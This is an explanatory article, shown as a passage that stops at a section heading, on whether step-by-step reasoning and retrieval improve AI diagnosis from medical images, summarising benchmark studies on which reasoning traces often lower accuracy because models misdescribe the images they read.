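# Step-by-step reasoning and evidence retrieval in AI diagnosis from medical images

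## Three ways for a medical AI to reach a diagnosis

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and writes text. Given a chest X-ray and a question about it, the model can name a disease, describe a shadow on a lung or draft a report. For years, medical AI mostly meant programs that did one narrow job, such as a pneumonia classifier that gave only a probability of pneumonia. A vision-language model can also write out steps on the way to its answer, and it can take in extra text along with the image, such as a journal article or the report on an earlier patient. Developers hope that either of these will make diagnoses more accurate, but both take time, and it is not obvious which helps more or whether the written steps can be trusted.

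A medical AI might be asked whether a chest X-ray shows a pneumothorax, which is air between the lung and the chest wall that can make the lung collapse. *A dataset of clinically generated visual questions and answers about radiology images* (Lau, Gayen and colleagues, 2018) gives this as an example of a question a junior trainee would ask. A senior trainee, who can already recognise the air, would ask how much there is, because the amount affects the decision about invasive treatment. The usual sign is a thin white line, the edge of the lung, with no blood vessels visible beyond it, but a fold of skin pressed against the detector can look much the same.

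A model can answer directly, with no written reasoning. It can write step-by-step reasoning before its answer, called a reasoning trace or chain-of-thought. Or it can answer after retrieval, in which software finds existing material and adds it to the model's input.

### From X-ray to text

Language models work on tokens, units of text about a word or part of a word long. An X-ray has no tokens, so a component called a vision encoder cuts the image into small squares and turns each square into a list of numbers. If the squares are 14 pixels wide, an image of 224 by 224 pixels produces 256 lists. Another network then converts these lists into the numerical form that the language model uses for words. In LLaVA, an early open design that *DrVD-Bench* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses as its illustration, this is a simple multi-layer network. The converted lists are called visual tokens, and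 they form a single sequence with the tokens of the question.

A hospital chest X-ray is often more than 2,000 pixels across, and shrinking it to 224 may erase a hairline lung edge before the language model processes anything. Newer encoders keep more detail but produce more tokens.

The model next computes, for every token it knows, the probability that this token comes next. The software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the computation again. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts*, write the routes as conditional probabilities. Let X be the question, Z the visual tokens and A the answer. The direct answer comes from

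P(A | X, Z).

With a reasoning trace made of tokens c₁ to cₙ, the probability of the whole output is

P(c₁ | X, Z) × P(c₂ | X, Z, c₁) × … × P(A | X, Z, c₁, …, cₙ).

The next token depends on everything to the right of the bar, which in the longer formula includes all the text so far. If an early sentence of the trace is "no lung edge is visible", every later token depends on that sentence as well as on the image. Wu and colleagues divide the trace into a first part that describes the image and a second that reasons from that description, so an error in the first can persist through the second even if the logic there is flawless. The visual tokens stay in the sequence, and a later sentence can in principle correct an earlier one. But Wu and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that, as a trace grows, the model's attention (the weights that set how much each part of the input counts)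 shifts from the visual tokens towards the text.

### The same question by each route

To get a direct answer, Wu and colleagues told models to reply with "a single word or phrase". For the X-ray above, the output would be "Yes", which is one or two tokens.

To get a reasoning trace, the researchers asked the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box, with a limit of 8,192 tokens. The output might read: "The heart is of normal size. A thin white line follows the curve of the upper left chest, and no vessels are visible outside it. A skin fold would probably continue past the chest wall, but this line does not, so there is a pneumothorax." Some newer models don't need this instruction because they have a thinking mode, a setting in which a model trained to reason writes a long trace before it answers. Longer traces delay the answer because the model generates tokens one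 at a time.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) instead adds retrieved material, R, to the model's input, so the answer comes from P(A | X, Z, R). R might be an article on telling skin folds from pneumothorax, or half a dozen old X-rays that resemble the new one, with their reports.

Finding such an article among millions requires an index. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025) describes how one was built for a system called Dr. CaBot. The system's builders collected about 3.5 million papers from 204 clinical journals. About 1.6 million had abstracts, which the builders ran through an embedding model. The model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have vectors that lie close together. The query becomes a vector too, and the search returns its nearest neighbours. If the query is a sentence about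 the X-ray, someone or something must have noticed the white line first. The image itself can be the query instead, but the encoder then has to capture the line, or the neighbours will resemble the X-ray in other respects.

A system can also combine reasoning with retrieval. An agent, meaning a model that can run searches by itself, may write some reasoning, look something up, read it, and search again with a better query. *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models* (2025) describes such a combination, and the text the system retrieved also raised the accuracy of a board-certified radiologist who read it. For a given case, a developer can therefore divide the available time between having the model write more reasoning and finding better material for it to read.

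### What there is to look up

The evidence nearest to the patient is the image itself, which a system can re-examine, for instance by enlarging the upper left corner. The findings are next. They are a radiologist's written description of what an image shows, without the diagnosis. Past cases pair an image with an already settled diagnosis. Medical literature covers diseases in general and contains nothing about the individual patient.

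*CURE* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that separates several of these. It has 500 cases, averaging eight images each, from Eurorad, the European Society of Radiology's collection of teaching cases. One patient is a 46-year-old man with HIV and hepatitis C who had a CT scan for liver lesions; his doctors also saw that his fingernails were underdeveloped. The written findings include bony outgrowths on both hip bones, small kneecaps, and small, dislocated bone ends at the elbows. Together, these suggest nail–patella syndrome, a rare inherited disorder, and a reader who had never heard of it could find it by searching for those terms. With only the scan, someone would have to recognise the outgrowths before knowing what to search for.

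GPT-5.2, a leading OpenAI model at the time, diagnosed much more accurately when given the radiologists' written findings than when given the images. With only the patient's history, it ranked the right diagnosis first in 16.4% of cases. Adding the images raised this to 25.4%, and adding the findings instead raised it to 54.2%. Gu and colleagues removed diagnostic labels from the findings, but the radiologists had written them for a teaching collection and knew the diagnosis, which presumably shaped what they chose to describe. Even so, an experiment that gives a model the findings tests a much easier task than reading a scan.

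### Why written reasoning looked promising

The hope for reasoning traces comes from work on problems without images. In 2022, researchers at Google found that large language models solved more arithmetic and logic problems when the prompt included worked examples with the intermediate steps written out. Another group found the same year that adding the phrase "let's think step by step" could be enough to improve results. The formula above suggests why. A model does a limited amount of computation for each token, but it can use a written intermediate result for every later token, much as a person doing long addition uses a carried digit. Wu and colleagues remark that gains in mathematics and science made it tempting to expect the same in medicine.

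The analogy is imperfect because the text of an arithmetic problem contains all the information from the start, so only bad reasoning can lead to a wrong answer. For the X-ray, the trace has to begin by describing the white line, and if the first sentence leaves it out, later reasoning can't recover it.

Doctors also have reason to want the steps even if they don't improve accuracy, because steps can be checked. If a model answers "yes, there is a lung edge at the top left", a radiologist can look there, whereas a bare "yes" can only be accepted or ignored. Zhou and colleagues describe the lack of interpretability as a long-standing barrier to the use of diagnostic AI in clinics. In their review *Foundation Models in Biomedical Imaging*, Muneer, Zhang and colleagues (2025) add that opaque systems prevent the auditing that accountability in high-stakes care requires, and that tying an answer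 to a region of the image matters for regulatory compliance as well as for trust. They also warn that models can fabricate plausible reasoning chains, in which case the radiologist is worse off than with a bare "yes".

### How researchers keep score

Most of the experiments use visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about an image. Accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly. Closed-ended questions, where the model answers yes or no or picks from a fixed list, are easy to mark, but guessing earns about half the marks on balanced yes/no questions and a quarter on questions with four options.

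Answers to open-ended questions are free text, so a person or a model has to grade them. When the correct answer was "right upper lobe", Lau and colleagues gave "right lung" half a point if the question was which lobe held the lesion, and a full point if it was only where the lesion was. For open-ended diagnosis, the model usually writes a ranked list. Hit@1 is the share of cases in which the first diagnosis is correct, and Hit@3 is the share in which one of the first three is correct. Doctors use different names for the same disease, so Gu and colleagues used another language model to decide what counted as a match. On 50 cases, its judgments closely matched a physician's (a kappa of 0.86, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

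Five question sets recur in this research:

- VQA-RAD, by Lau and colleagues, has 3,515 questions that clinical trainees wrote about 315 images of the head, chest and abdomen, 107 of them chest X-rays.
- *SLAKE*, by Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2021), has 14,028 questions in English and Chinese about 642 radiology images, on which physicians also marked the organs and diseases.
- *PATHVQA*, by He, Zhang and colleagues (2020), has 32,799 questions, about half of them yes/no, which software generated from the captions of 4,998 pathology images in textbooks and an online library.
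- *PMC-VQA*, by Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), draws 227,000 questions from 149,000 images in published papers and tests models both by multiple choice and by free text.
- *OmniMedVQA*, by Hu, Li and colleagues (2024), is the most varied in its images, with 127,995 multiple-choice questions about 118,010 images of 12 types, from skin photographs to MRI.

Many of these questions don't require a diagnosis. In OmniMedVQA, 19,427 items require only identifying the type of image, and one SLAKE question is whether the picture contains the left lung. Step-by-step reasoning helps little with such questions, so an average score over a whole dataset is a weaker measure of diagnostic ability than it seems.

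The question format matters at least as much. With history and images, GPT-5.2 scored 87.4% on Gu and colleagues' cases when it could choose among four or five diagnoses, but its Hit@1 on the same cases was 25.4%. Without the images, its multiple-choice score was 87.0%. GPT-5.2 had helped to write some of the wrong options, which might have raised its score, but Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Preview scored similarly, with 88.4% with the images and 89.8% without. The history and the list of options were evidently enough to answer most of the questions. This is not true of every dataset. On PMC-VQA's multiple-choice questions, the older GPT-4, working without images, scored 25.7%, about what guessing would yield, and 89.3% when Zhang and colleagues gave it the captions from the original papers.

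### A right answer with a wrong reason

Accuracy measures only the answer. A reasoning trace has qualities of its own, and it can have some without others. Suppose an X-ray shows a small pneumothorax at the top of the left lung and, on the same side, a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to let the air out. The model's trace describes a thin white line along the right chest wall, which is the wrong side, with no vessels visible beyond it. The trace then rules out a skin fold because the line is too sharp, and the model correctly answers that there is a pneumothorax.

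The answer is correct and earns full marks. The trace is also plausible, meaning convincing to a reader, because it includes the textbook sign and rules out the usual mimic. But the image shows no line on the right, so the statement fails on grounding, which is the degree to which a statement depends on what is in the image or in the source it cites.

Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace reflects what determined the answer, and here the example leaves the matter open. Chest drains mostly appear in X-rays of patients who have had a pneumothorax, so a model could learn in training to answer yes whenever it detects a tube. If that happened, the trace is unfaithful, since the drain is nowhere in it. If the answer really did follow from the non-existent line, the trace is faithful and still false. A radiologist can check grounding by looking at the X-ray. To check faithfulness, someone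 has to interfere, for example by erasing the drain from the image and seeing whether the "yes" turns into a "no". (Gu and colleagues use the word differently: in their paper a model is faithful when it sticks to the documents retrieved for it, which is closer to grounding.)

AI models probably do sometimes reach the right diagnosis without the visual evidence for it. Zhou and colleagues digitally erased lesions from CT scans and tested whether models could detect the change. OpenAI's o3 detected it 19% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 16%, both worse than chance, yet on questions asking for the CT diagnosis, o3 scored 52% and Gemini 71%. The two tasks used different questions, so the scores do not show that a model diagnosed any particular scan correctly while missing its lesion.

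## Step-by-step prompts against one-line answers on medical images

The simplest way to test written reasoning is to ask a model the same questions twice, requesting only the answer once and the steps the other time. Wu and colleagues did this with seven models on VQA-RAD, SLAKE, PathVQA, PMC-VQA and OmniMedVQA, using the single-phrase and boxed-answer prompts described earlier. The table gives each model's average percentage accuracy over the five question sets, from three runs.

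| Model | Kind | Direct answer | Step by step | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4-fast | general, closed | 58.41 | 57.02 | −1.39 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | general, open | 62.43 | 59.10 | −3.33 |
| GPT-4o-mini | general, closed | 50.47 | 46.22 | −4.25 |
| InternVL3-8B | general, open | 63.17 | 58.19 | −4.98 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | general, closed | 72.13 | 67.04 | −5.09 |
| Lingshu-7B | medical | 70.41 | 61.87 | −8.54 |
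| Hulu-Med-7B | medical | 76.42 | 62.09 | −14.33 |

(An ending such as 8B gives a model's size, here about eight billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Models this small can run on a hospital's own server.)

All seven models did worse with step-by-step reasoning. Scores fell in 34 of the 35 pairings of a model with a question set, and the exception, InternVL3-8B on PathVQA, rose by only 0.08 points. The losses varied widely. Gemini-3-Flash lost 14 points on PMC-VQA and less than one on OmniMedVQA, while Hulu-Med-7B lost 24 on SLAKE and five on OmniMedVQA.

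The two models built for medicine lost the most, so a lack of medical knowledge is an unlikely cause. Step-by-step prompting raised Qwen3-VL's accuracy on five non-medical question sets, which cover school science, diagrams, mathematics with figures and ordinary photographs, so that model is not simply bad at reasoning. Wu and colleagues conclude that the problem is in reading the medical images. The medical models may also do worse because they were trained to answer briefly. Several of the medical question sets come with a training portion in which most answers are a word or two, and a developer who trains on it also teaches the model to give short answers. A request for paragraphs then differs from what the model has practised.

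### How a misreading spreads

Wu and colleagues call their explanation the medical perception bottleneck. In their account, the encoder embeds the image, the model describes the image in words, and the model then reasons from those words. As before, X is the question and Z is the visual tokens. The model samples its description, c₁ to cₖ, from P(c₁, …, cₖ | X, Z) and the rest of the trace, cₖ₊₁ to cₙ, from P(cₖ₊₁, …, cₙ | X, Z, c₁, …, cₖ).

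In the example of the X-ray with the thin white line, the model has to compress hundreds of lists of numbers into a sentence at the second stage. If the line is faint, the most likely sentence may be "the lungs are clear", and once that is in the trace, the natural continuation is that there is no pneumothorax. When the model answers directly, it doesn't have to write that sentence, so a weak signal from the line can raise the probability of "Yes" from 40% to 60% without the model having to name the cause.

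The harm depends on how often the model rechecks the image and corrects its own description. As an invented example, suppose a model describes the line correctly in 65% of X-rays. It answers correctly 95% of the time after a correct description and 15% of the time after a wrong one. Its accuracy with reasoning is 0.65 × 0.95 + 0.35 × 0.15, or 67%. If the same model gets 72% when it answers directly, reasoning lowers its accuracy by five points even though its logic is nearly faultless. If it described 80% of the X-rays correctly, its accuracy would rise to 79%. Accuracy would also reach 79% if the descriptions didn't improve but the model rechecked the image and answered correctly after half of its wrong descriptions.

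Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *M3CoTBench*, found real traces that went wrong in this way. In one, a model given a photograph of an eye treated secondary features, a narrow angle at the front of the eye and deposits on the iris, as the main evidence. It concluded that the patient had angle-closure glaucoma and chose the wrong treatment. In another, a model asked about a blood cell focused on the shape of the nucleus and neglected the granules around it, which define that type of cell. Later steps tended to justify the early mistake, so the finished explanation read well.

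Zhang (2026), in *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong*, measured how often a model's own text overrides the image, though on non-medical pictures, asking, for example, which of two overlapping shapes is in front. Zhang had each model write its reasoning, cut off the concluding sentence, and then swapped the picture for a matching one in which the other shape was in front. An answer based on the picture should then change. On a scale where 100 means the answer always follows the picture, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 62 when it answered directly and 8 when its own text stayed in place. On photographs that Zhang mirrored left to right, the average score for seven open models dropped from 70 to 3. In terms of the arithmetic above, these models almost never recover from a wrong description.

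Zhang also looked at 3,014 questions that open models got right when answering directly but wrong when reasoning step by step. In 57% of them, the reasoning trace ended with a false statement about which shape was in front. In another 24%, the statement was true, so the error was not one of perception, but the model still chose the wrong option, usually because the relation was reversed in the question.

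Zhang's tests produced little evidence for one part of the explanation, that the models do worse because their attention drifts away from the image. If that were the cause, showing the image again after the reasoning should help, but it recovered at most 0.8 points. Meaningless filler of the same length also did little harm, as long as it came in a separate turn before the answer. The open models did worse because of the content of what they had written.

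The newest closed models did better. Reasoning did not hurt the six that Zhang tested, because their written statements were as accurate as their direct answers. Three of them, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Astra and Gemini-4-Argon, also based their answers on the picture when Zhang swapped it for one that contradicted their text. Zhang's overlapping hexagons are much easier to describe than a faint lung edge, so the result may not apply to X-rays. Still, the best models now seem to have partly overcome the weakness seen in the March 2026 scores.

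### Blurred, black and missing images

If reasoning depends on a description of the image, degrading the image should hurt reasoning more than it hurts direct answers. Wu and colleagues tested this by running Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3-8B on blurred OmniMedVQA images. Accuracy with reasoning dropped sharply as the blur increased. The accuracy of direct answers declined more gradually, and a fair share of it remained even under severe blur. The same thing happened when they replaced the images with black rectangles or left them out.

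A model that stays accurate without the X-ray must be getting answers from the wording of the question, the list of options, or knowledge of which answers are common. Wu and colleagues call this pseudo-robustness, and it doesn't count in favour of direct answers. The model still guesses this way when it has the image. Suppose it gets 50 questions out of 100 right without images and 77 with them. The images then add a net 27 correct answers, and the score of 77 greatly overstates how well the model would do on questions that contain no such clues. GPT-5.2 is an extreme case, since its multiple-choice score on the Eurorad cases hardly changed when the images were missing. The danger for a patient is a confident, ordinary-sounding answer about a scan that failed to load, or about a disease that is rare among people with that history.

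Direct answers may have scored higher on the five question sets partly because of better guessing. A model that first describes the image, and then bases its answer on that description, benefits less from well-informed guesses. That lowers its score on a benchmark where the common answer is usually right, but it might not lower accuracy for real patients, whose doctors ordered the scan because the common answer wasn't good enough.

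The steeper fall with reasoning does not prove the bottleneck, because part of the difference could come from the model rightly declining to answer when the image shows nothing. Given a black rectangle, a model that reasons may well write that there is nothing to see and not choose an answer, which earns no marks. The prompt for a single word pushes the model to guess, and guesses are sometimes right. The blurred images are stronger evidence, at least at mild levels of blur, because the model still has something to describe.

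### Marking the lesion and describing the image

The more direct test is to correct the model's description of the image and see whether its reasoning improves. Wu and colleagues did this on SLAKE, the only one of their five medical question sets with marked regions. They gave the models the coordinates of a box around the relevant region, a written description of the image, or both. A stronger AI model, not a doctor, wrote the descriptions, which they call expert-level. The table shows accuracy on SLAKE in per cent.

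| Model | Direct, no hints | Direct, both hints | Reasoning, no hints | Reasoning, both hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 71.91 | 84.35 | 66.16 | 84.45 |
| InternVL3-8B | 73.99 | 85.11 | 68.71 | 85.29 |
| Lingshu-7B | 82.00 | 85.57 | 75.77 | 85.77 |
| Hulu-Med-7B | 87.37 | 88.50 | 63.24 | 77.85 |

The hints improved reasoning more than direct answers in all four models, as the hypothesis predicts. The more helpful hint varied by model. The description alone raised Qwen3-VL-8B's reasoning score from 66.16% to 81.24%. Lingshu-7B gained seven points from the box and under three from the description, perhaps because a model trained on medical text already has the vocabulary and mostly needs help locating the relevant part of the image.

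With the hints, the two methods drew roughly level in three of the models. Wu and colleagues call this a reversal of the ranking, but reasoning led by only 0.10, 0.18 and 0.20 points. The experiment supports the claim that poor description causes much of the harm, but it gives no sign that reasoning adds anything once the description is good. In Hulu-Med-7B, reasoning stayed more than ten points behind direct answers even with both hints. Wu and colleagues suspect that this model's direct answers rely on patterns of medical language. The habit of brevity could also contribute.

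The hints may also have given answers away. If the question is which organ is abnormal and the description mentions a mass in the liver, the model only has to copy the answer. That would raise both methods to about the same accuracy, whatever was wrong with them before. Three of the four models did score near 85% with both methods. A cleaner experiment would separately score the questions that the description doesn't answer.

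Wu and colleagues then gave the models wrong boxes and wrong descriptions, and accuracy with reasoning fell severely. This drop fits the idea that the trace builds on whatever description it starts from, but it is weaker evidence than the recovery, since false statements in a prompt would mislead almost any model. It matters for their proposal to take such hints from existing paperwork, such as referral notes and earlier reports, because an out-of-date note would be a wrong hint.

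### Scoring, hidden thinking and trained reasoning

The two prompts also differ in the style of answer they encourage. Reference answers to open-ended questions in these sets are usually short, and a prompt for a single word or phrase steers the model towards the same style. If the reference is "pneumonia" and the model answers "consolidation, probably infectious", a strict marker gives no credit. Some of the drop in score with step-by-step prompts could therefore come from how answers are worded rather than from worse diagnosis.

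*Diagnostic Accuracy of Open-Source Vision-Language Models on Diverse Medical Imaging Tasks* (Müller-Franzes, Jutz and colleagues, 2025) compared five open-source models on 22,349 images from 7,461 patients. The models had to answer in JSON, a rigid format that software can read. In the reasoning condition, the prompt also said "Explain your choices first." Microsoft's Phi-4 then stopped producing valid JSON, and its accuracy fell to zero or close to it on all five tasks, including endoscopy, where it had scored 79.3% without that instruction. This is an extreme case of a formatting failure lowering a score, and it doesn't show that explaining its choices made the model worse at reading images.

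The other four gave mixed results:

- Mistral 3.1 improved on three of the five tasks: colon pathology, eye photographs and endoscopy.
- Qwen2.5 got worse on the same three.
- Llama 3.2 improved on colon pathology and on nothing else.
- Gemma 3 improved on endoscopy and got worse on the other tasks.

In one endoscopy image, Mistral 3.1 first reported an ulcer and an erosion and missed a polyp. After explaining its answer, it found the polyp but also called it a tumour.

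These results seem to contradict Wu and colleagues, and Mistral 3.1 may be a real counterexample, but the scores before reasoning suggest another possible explanation. Before reasoning, Mistral 3.1 scored 29.9% on colon pathology, a yes/no task where guessing would get about half right. Phi-4 scored 69.6%, and the two figures add up to almost exactly 100. On another yes/no task, deciding whether a newborn's jaundice needed treatment, Qwen2.5 scored 58.3% and Llama 3.2 scored 41.7%, which add up to exactly 100. This pattern would be expected if one model said yes to nearly everything and the other said no. If so, anything that made Mistral 3.1 vary its answers on colon pathology would have raised its score, and anything that made Qwen2.5 vary its answers on that task could have lowered its score, without either model reading the slides any better or worse. No model reached 20% on the eye photographs,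 where they had to pick one of five grades of diabetic damage, and it is hard to learn much about reasoning from tasks that the models could not do in the first place.

*M3CoTBench* is a better check on whether scoring explains the losses. Jiang and colleagues took 1,079 images from 55 public datasets, covering 24 types of examination. GPT-4o wrote one question per image, and other models and an experienced doctor checked the questions. Two language models each picked out the final answer from the output and judged whether it matched the reference in meaning, so wordy answers lost no marks. Still, 15 of 18 models did worse when they reasoned step by step. Two of them were also in Wu and colleagues' experiment. Lingshu-7B lost 7.9 points, against 8.5 in the earlier table, and Qwen3-VL-8B lost 4.7, against 3.3. Since the losses were similar with different questions and more lenient marking,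 scoring explains little of the effect, at least for these two models.

The effect was close to zero among the leading closed models. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 0.14 points, Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 0.27 and GPT-5 lost 0.47, a difference of at most five answers out of 1,079. One reason may be that these models were reasoning in both conditions. Some closed models reason before they reply without showing the text, and a prompt for a bare answer affects only the visible reply. GPT-5 often skipped the written steps even when Jiang and colleagues asked for them, and it took only 1.1 times as long with the reasoning prompt as without. GPT-4.1, which has no thinking mode, took five times as long and gained 1.3 points. The same may be true of Gemini-3-Flash and Grok-4-fast in Wu and colleagues' table, since both can reason before replying.

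The only other models to gain were the two "Thinking" versions of Qwen3-VL, which Alibaba trained to write long traces. The smaller rose from 48.3% to 52.8% and the larger from 52.0% to 55.5%. These models write out steps whatever the prompt, so the gains don't show how reasoning compares with no reasoning. It is more useful to compare them with the ordinary versions of the same size. The Thinking versions with the reasoning prompt beat the ordinary versions answering directly by 1.5 and 0.8 points. Training had apparently removed the harm from step-by-step reasoning but added very little accuracy. It doesn't always remove the harm, since LLaVA-CoT, another model trained to reason in steps, lost 3.4 points. The losses in the first table come from models that were told to reason in a prompt, so they are a poor guide to models that learned to reason in training.

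### Medicine without images

Step-by-step prompting can also lower scores on tasks without images, which suggests that misread images are not the only cause of the harm. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), a different group from the Wu and colleagues who ran the image experiments, tested 95 language models in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*. The 87 tasks were drawn from health records, case reports and online consultations in nine languages. Step-by-step prompting lowered the overall scores of 82 models (86.3%). Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 1.6 points, DeepSeek-R1 lost 2.1 and GPT-4o lost 3.5. The other 13 models gained between 0.1 and 2.2 points. Weaker models generally lost more. The researchers rewrote the prompts four times for four of the models, and the direction of the effect stayed the same.

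So reasoning can do harm even without an image, which means the perception bottleneck can't be the full explanation. The traces still failed in familiar ways. A second AI model checked them for claims that neither the record nor medical knowledge supported, and found some in 7.7% of GPT-4o's traces and in about a quarter of those from two large open models. A doctor who reviewed the errors noticed past illnesses presented as current. Numbers and abbreviations appeared more often in traces that ended in a wrong answer. The loss was smaller when a trace covered more of the medical concepts in the record. It increased with trace length, from roughly 5% in the shortest tenth of GPT-4o's traces to 15% in the longest. Long traces do go with hard cases, but direct answers on the same records declined much less.

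A model reading a written record could copy the words exactly, but it loses information when it restates them instead. The general problem is probably that the model restates the evidence and then relies on the restatement. Images would then be an especially bad case, because they have no words to copy.

Format probably also plays a part. In many of the tasks, the model has to extract items from a note, and it gets credit for an item only if the item and all its details match. For summaries and answers to questions, the score measures how many words overlap with a reference text. Both methods tend to mark a model down when its reasoning leads it to different wording. For one analysis, Wu, Xie and colleagues kept only models that gave usable answers more than 90% of the time when reasoning, which suggests that others fell short of that.

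*Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on seven tasks designed to provoke hallucinations, defined as output that is false, inconsistent or unsupported by the evidence, in ways that could change a clinical decision. Adding a step-by-step instruction significantly reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of the comparisons, almost the same percentage as in the preceding result but in the opposite direction. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 87.6% to above 97%.

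The two results are compatible because the tasks are so different. Some of Kim and colleagues' questions are traps that present a randomly chosen answer as correct, list only wrong options, or ask about something nonsensical. Others ask for the title or link of a medical article. The text of a trap question is short and clear, and the model only has to check it against medical facts from its training. A model that answers immediately tends to accept the premise, but one that writes out its steps may detect that the proposed diagnosis doesn't fit. With the health records, much of the task is finding a detail in a long, untidy note and reporting it accurately. This often requires no reasoning, and each extra sentence the model writes could introduce an error.

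The medical image questions mostly resemble the second kind. Jiang and colleagues point to an earlier benchmark of non-medical images in which reasoning lowered performance on most perception tasks but on only about half of the reasoning tasks. When a question requires no deduction, a written trace can at best correctly repeat what the model has already detected. Nail–patella syndrome is different because someone who has seen the bony outgrowths still has to connect them with the other signs, and written reasoning might be worthwhile for that second step.

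## Longer thinking on radiology cases with many images

Radiologists often have to connect signs from several images, which question sets with one image per question hardly test. *Medical Thinking with Multiple Images* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MedThinkVQA to test this skill. It has 720 test cases from the Eurorad teaching collection, with eight images each on average. Most cases mix types of image, such as ultrasound and CT, and 30% include scans of the same patient from different dates. The model gets the patient's history and the images and must pick one of five diagnoses.

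One case has nine CT slices of a 26-year-old woman with weight loss and discomfort after meals. Some slices show part of her bowel squeezed between two arteries. Others show arteries pressing on two of her veins, one near the kidney and one in the pelvis. OpenAI's GPT-5 chose the option for the squeezed bowel alone, though it wrote that other compressions "may be present". Yao and colleagues count the answer as wrong because it leaves out the veins.

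### How the easy cases were filtered out

Yao and colleagues started with 2,996 cases for which the radiologists had listed at least five possible diagnoses. They dropped 137 because the history named one of the options, even if only as a suspicion. They then gave the history and the options, without images, to four large language models, and dropped the 1,074 cases that all four got right. Four smaller models, trained for the task, did the same for another 180. A last cut of 706 cases dealt with two other problems. The right answer had been the longest option in over half of the cases, and some diseases and image types were too common. (These cuts leave 899 cases, and Yao and colleagues do not explain how they got from there to 720.)

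The wrong options come from the radiologist's list of possible diagnoses. When the list was too long, Yao and colleagues kept the diagnoses that o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, had wrongly chosen, and filled any remaining places at random from the rest of the list.

The filtering made a big difference. Before it, the four large models scored between 56% and 61% without images. On the final set, the best model tested, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 57.2% with the images. Yao and colleagues removed cases in which the history points to the diagnosis, which are common in ordinary practice. Teaching collections also favour rare and instructive diseases.

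The test is easier than practice in other ways. The right diagnosis is always on the list, and the case's author has already picked out the informative images from scans that can run to hundreds of slices. Two clinicians, a radiologist and a surgeon, reviewed 96 of the cases and judged 88% of the images useful for the diagnosis. Given the same history, images and options as the models, they answered 74 of the 96 cases (77%) correctly.

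The filter did make the score depend on the images. With a low thinking setting, GPT-5.2 scored 36.5% from the history alone and 52.9% with the images. Removing the images had barely changed its score on the multiple-choice questions that Gu and colleagues made from the same collection.

I would not read much into scores in the thirties, though.

The one-billion-parameter version of InternVL3.5, a family of open models, scored 37.8%, higher than the versions with 8, 14 and 30 billion. Comparing a single model with thinking on and off avoids some of the problems of comparing different models.

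### Thinking on and off

GPT-5.2 got 49.6% of the cases right with thinking off and 54.9% at its highest setting. GPT-5-mini rose from 33.1% to 39.7% and GPT-5-nano from 24.4% to 30.8%, although their lowest setting is "minimal" rather than off. (In their text, Yao and colleagues put the starting scores of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini at 49.9% and 33.2%. The figures here follow from their counts of correct answers.)

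The two larger models made most of their gains with low thinking. GPT-5-mini gained 6.0 of its 6.7 points between minimal and low. GPT-5.2 gained 3.3 of its 5.3 points between off and low, and it did slightly worse at high than at medium. A score on 720 cases has a standard error of nearly two points, so the differences between medium and the settings above it could easily be due to chance.

Alibaba's open Qwen models show how much the effect can vary. The last column gives the change in the number of correct answers out of 720.

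| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 31.4% | 21.0% | −75 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 32.5% | 30.0% | −18 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 34.4% | 37.6% | +23 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 36.9% | 44.2% | +52 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 45.0% | 50.6% | +40 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 41.1% | 45.0% | +28 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 45.3% | 51.3% | +43 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 45.7% | 52.2% | +47 |
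| Qwen3-VL-2B | 29.7% | 27.9% | −13 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 26.9% | 28.9% | +14 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 31.3% | 29.2% | −15 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 31.1% | 29.6% | −11 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 34.3% | 32.9% | −10 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B | 35.3% | 35.3% | 0 |

(A name ending in A3B means that the model uses only about three billion of its parameters for each token.)

Thinking made the two smallest Qwen3.5 models less accurate and all the larger ones more accurate. In the older Qwen3-VL family, it helped only the 4B model, and even the largest, with 235 billion parameters, did not improve. Yao and colleagues suggest that Qwen3.5 is better at reading images and combining them, so extra thinking refines its conclusions, while Qwen3-VL uses the extra tokens to elaborate on its misreadings. That may be right, but without thinking, Qwen3.5-4B was slightly less accurate than Qwen3-VL-235B, and thinking still gave it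 23 more correct answers. How the developers trained the models to think could matter as much as how well the models read images.

With thinking, the smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, fell from 31.4% to 21%, about what random guessing would get. Yao and colleagues say that it mostly repeats its wrong readings of the images and that the errors accumulate. A model this small may also fail to reach a sensible answer after a long reasoning trace. Some of its correct answers without thinking may have been guesses that didn't depend on the images, and thinking may have led it away from them.

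Longer thinking also raised some models' scores when they saw no images. Yao and colleagues tested several models on the patient's history and answer options alone. GPT-5 scored 28.1% with minimal thinking and 32.6% with medium thinking, a gain of 4.6 points, compared with 8.1 points when it had 80% of the images. For Qwen3.5-27B, thinking added 6.0 points without images and 5.6 with all of them, but for GPT-5-mini it added only 2.2 points without images and 6.5 with them. The questions a model gains on may differ between the two conditions, but in at least some models, much of the benefit could come from thinking harder about the history and ruling out options.

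### A radiologist's summary and the model's own

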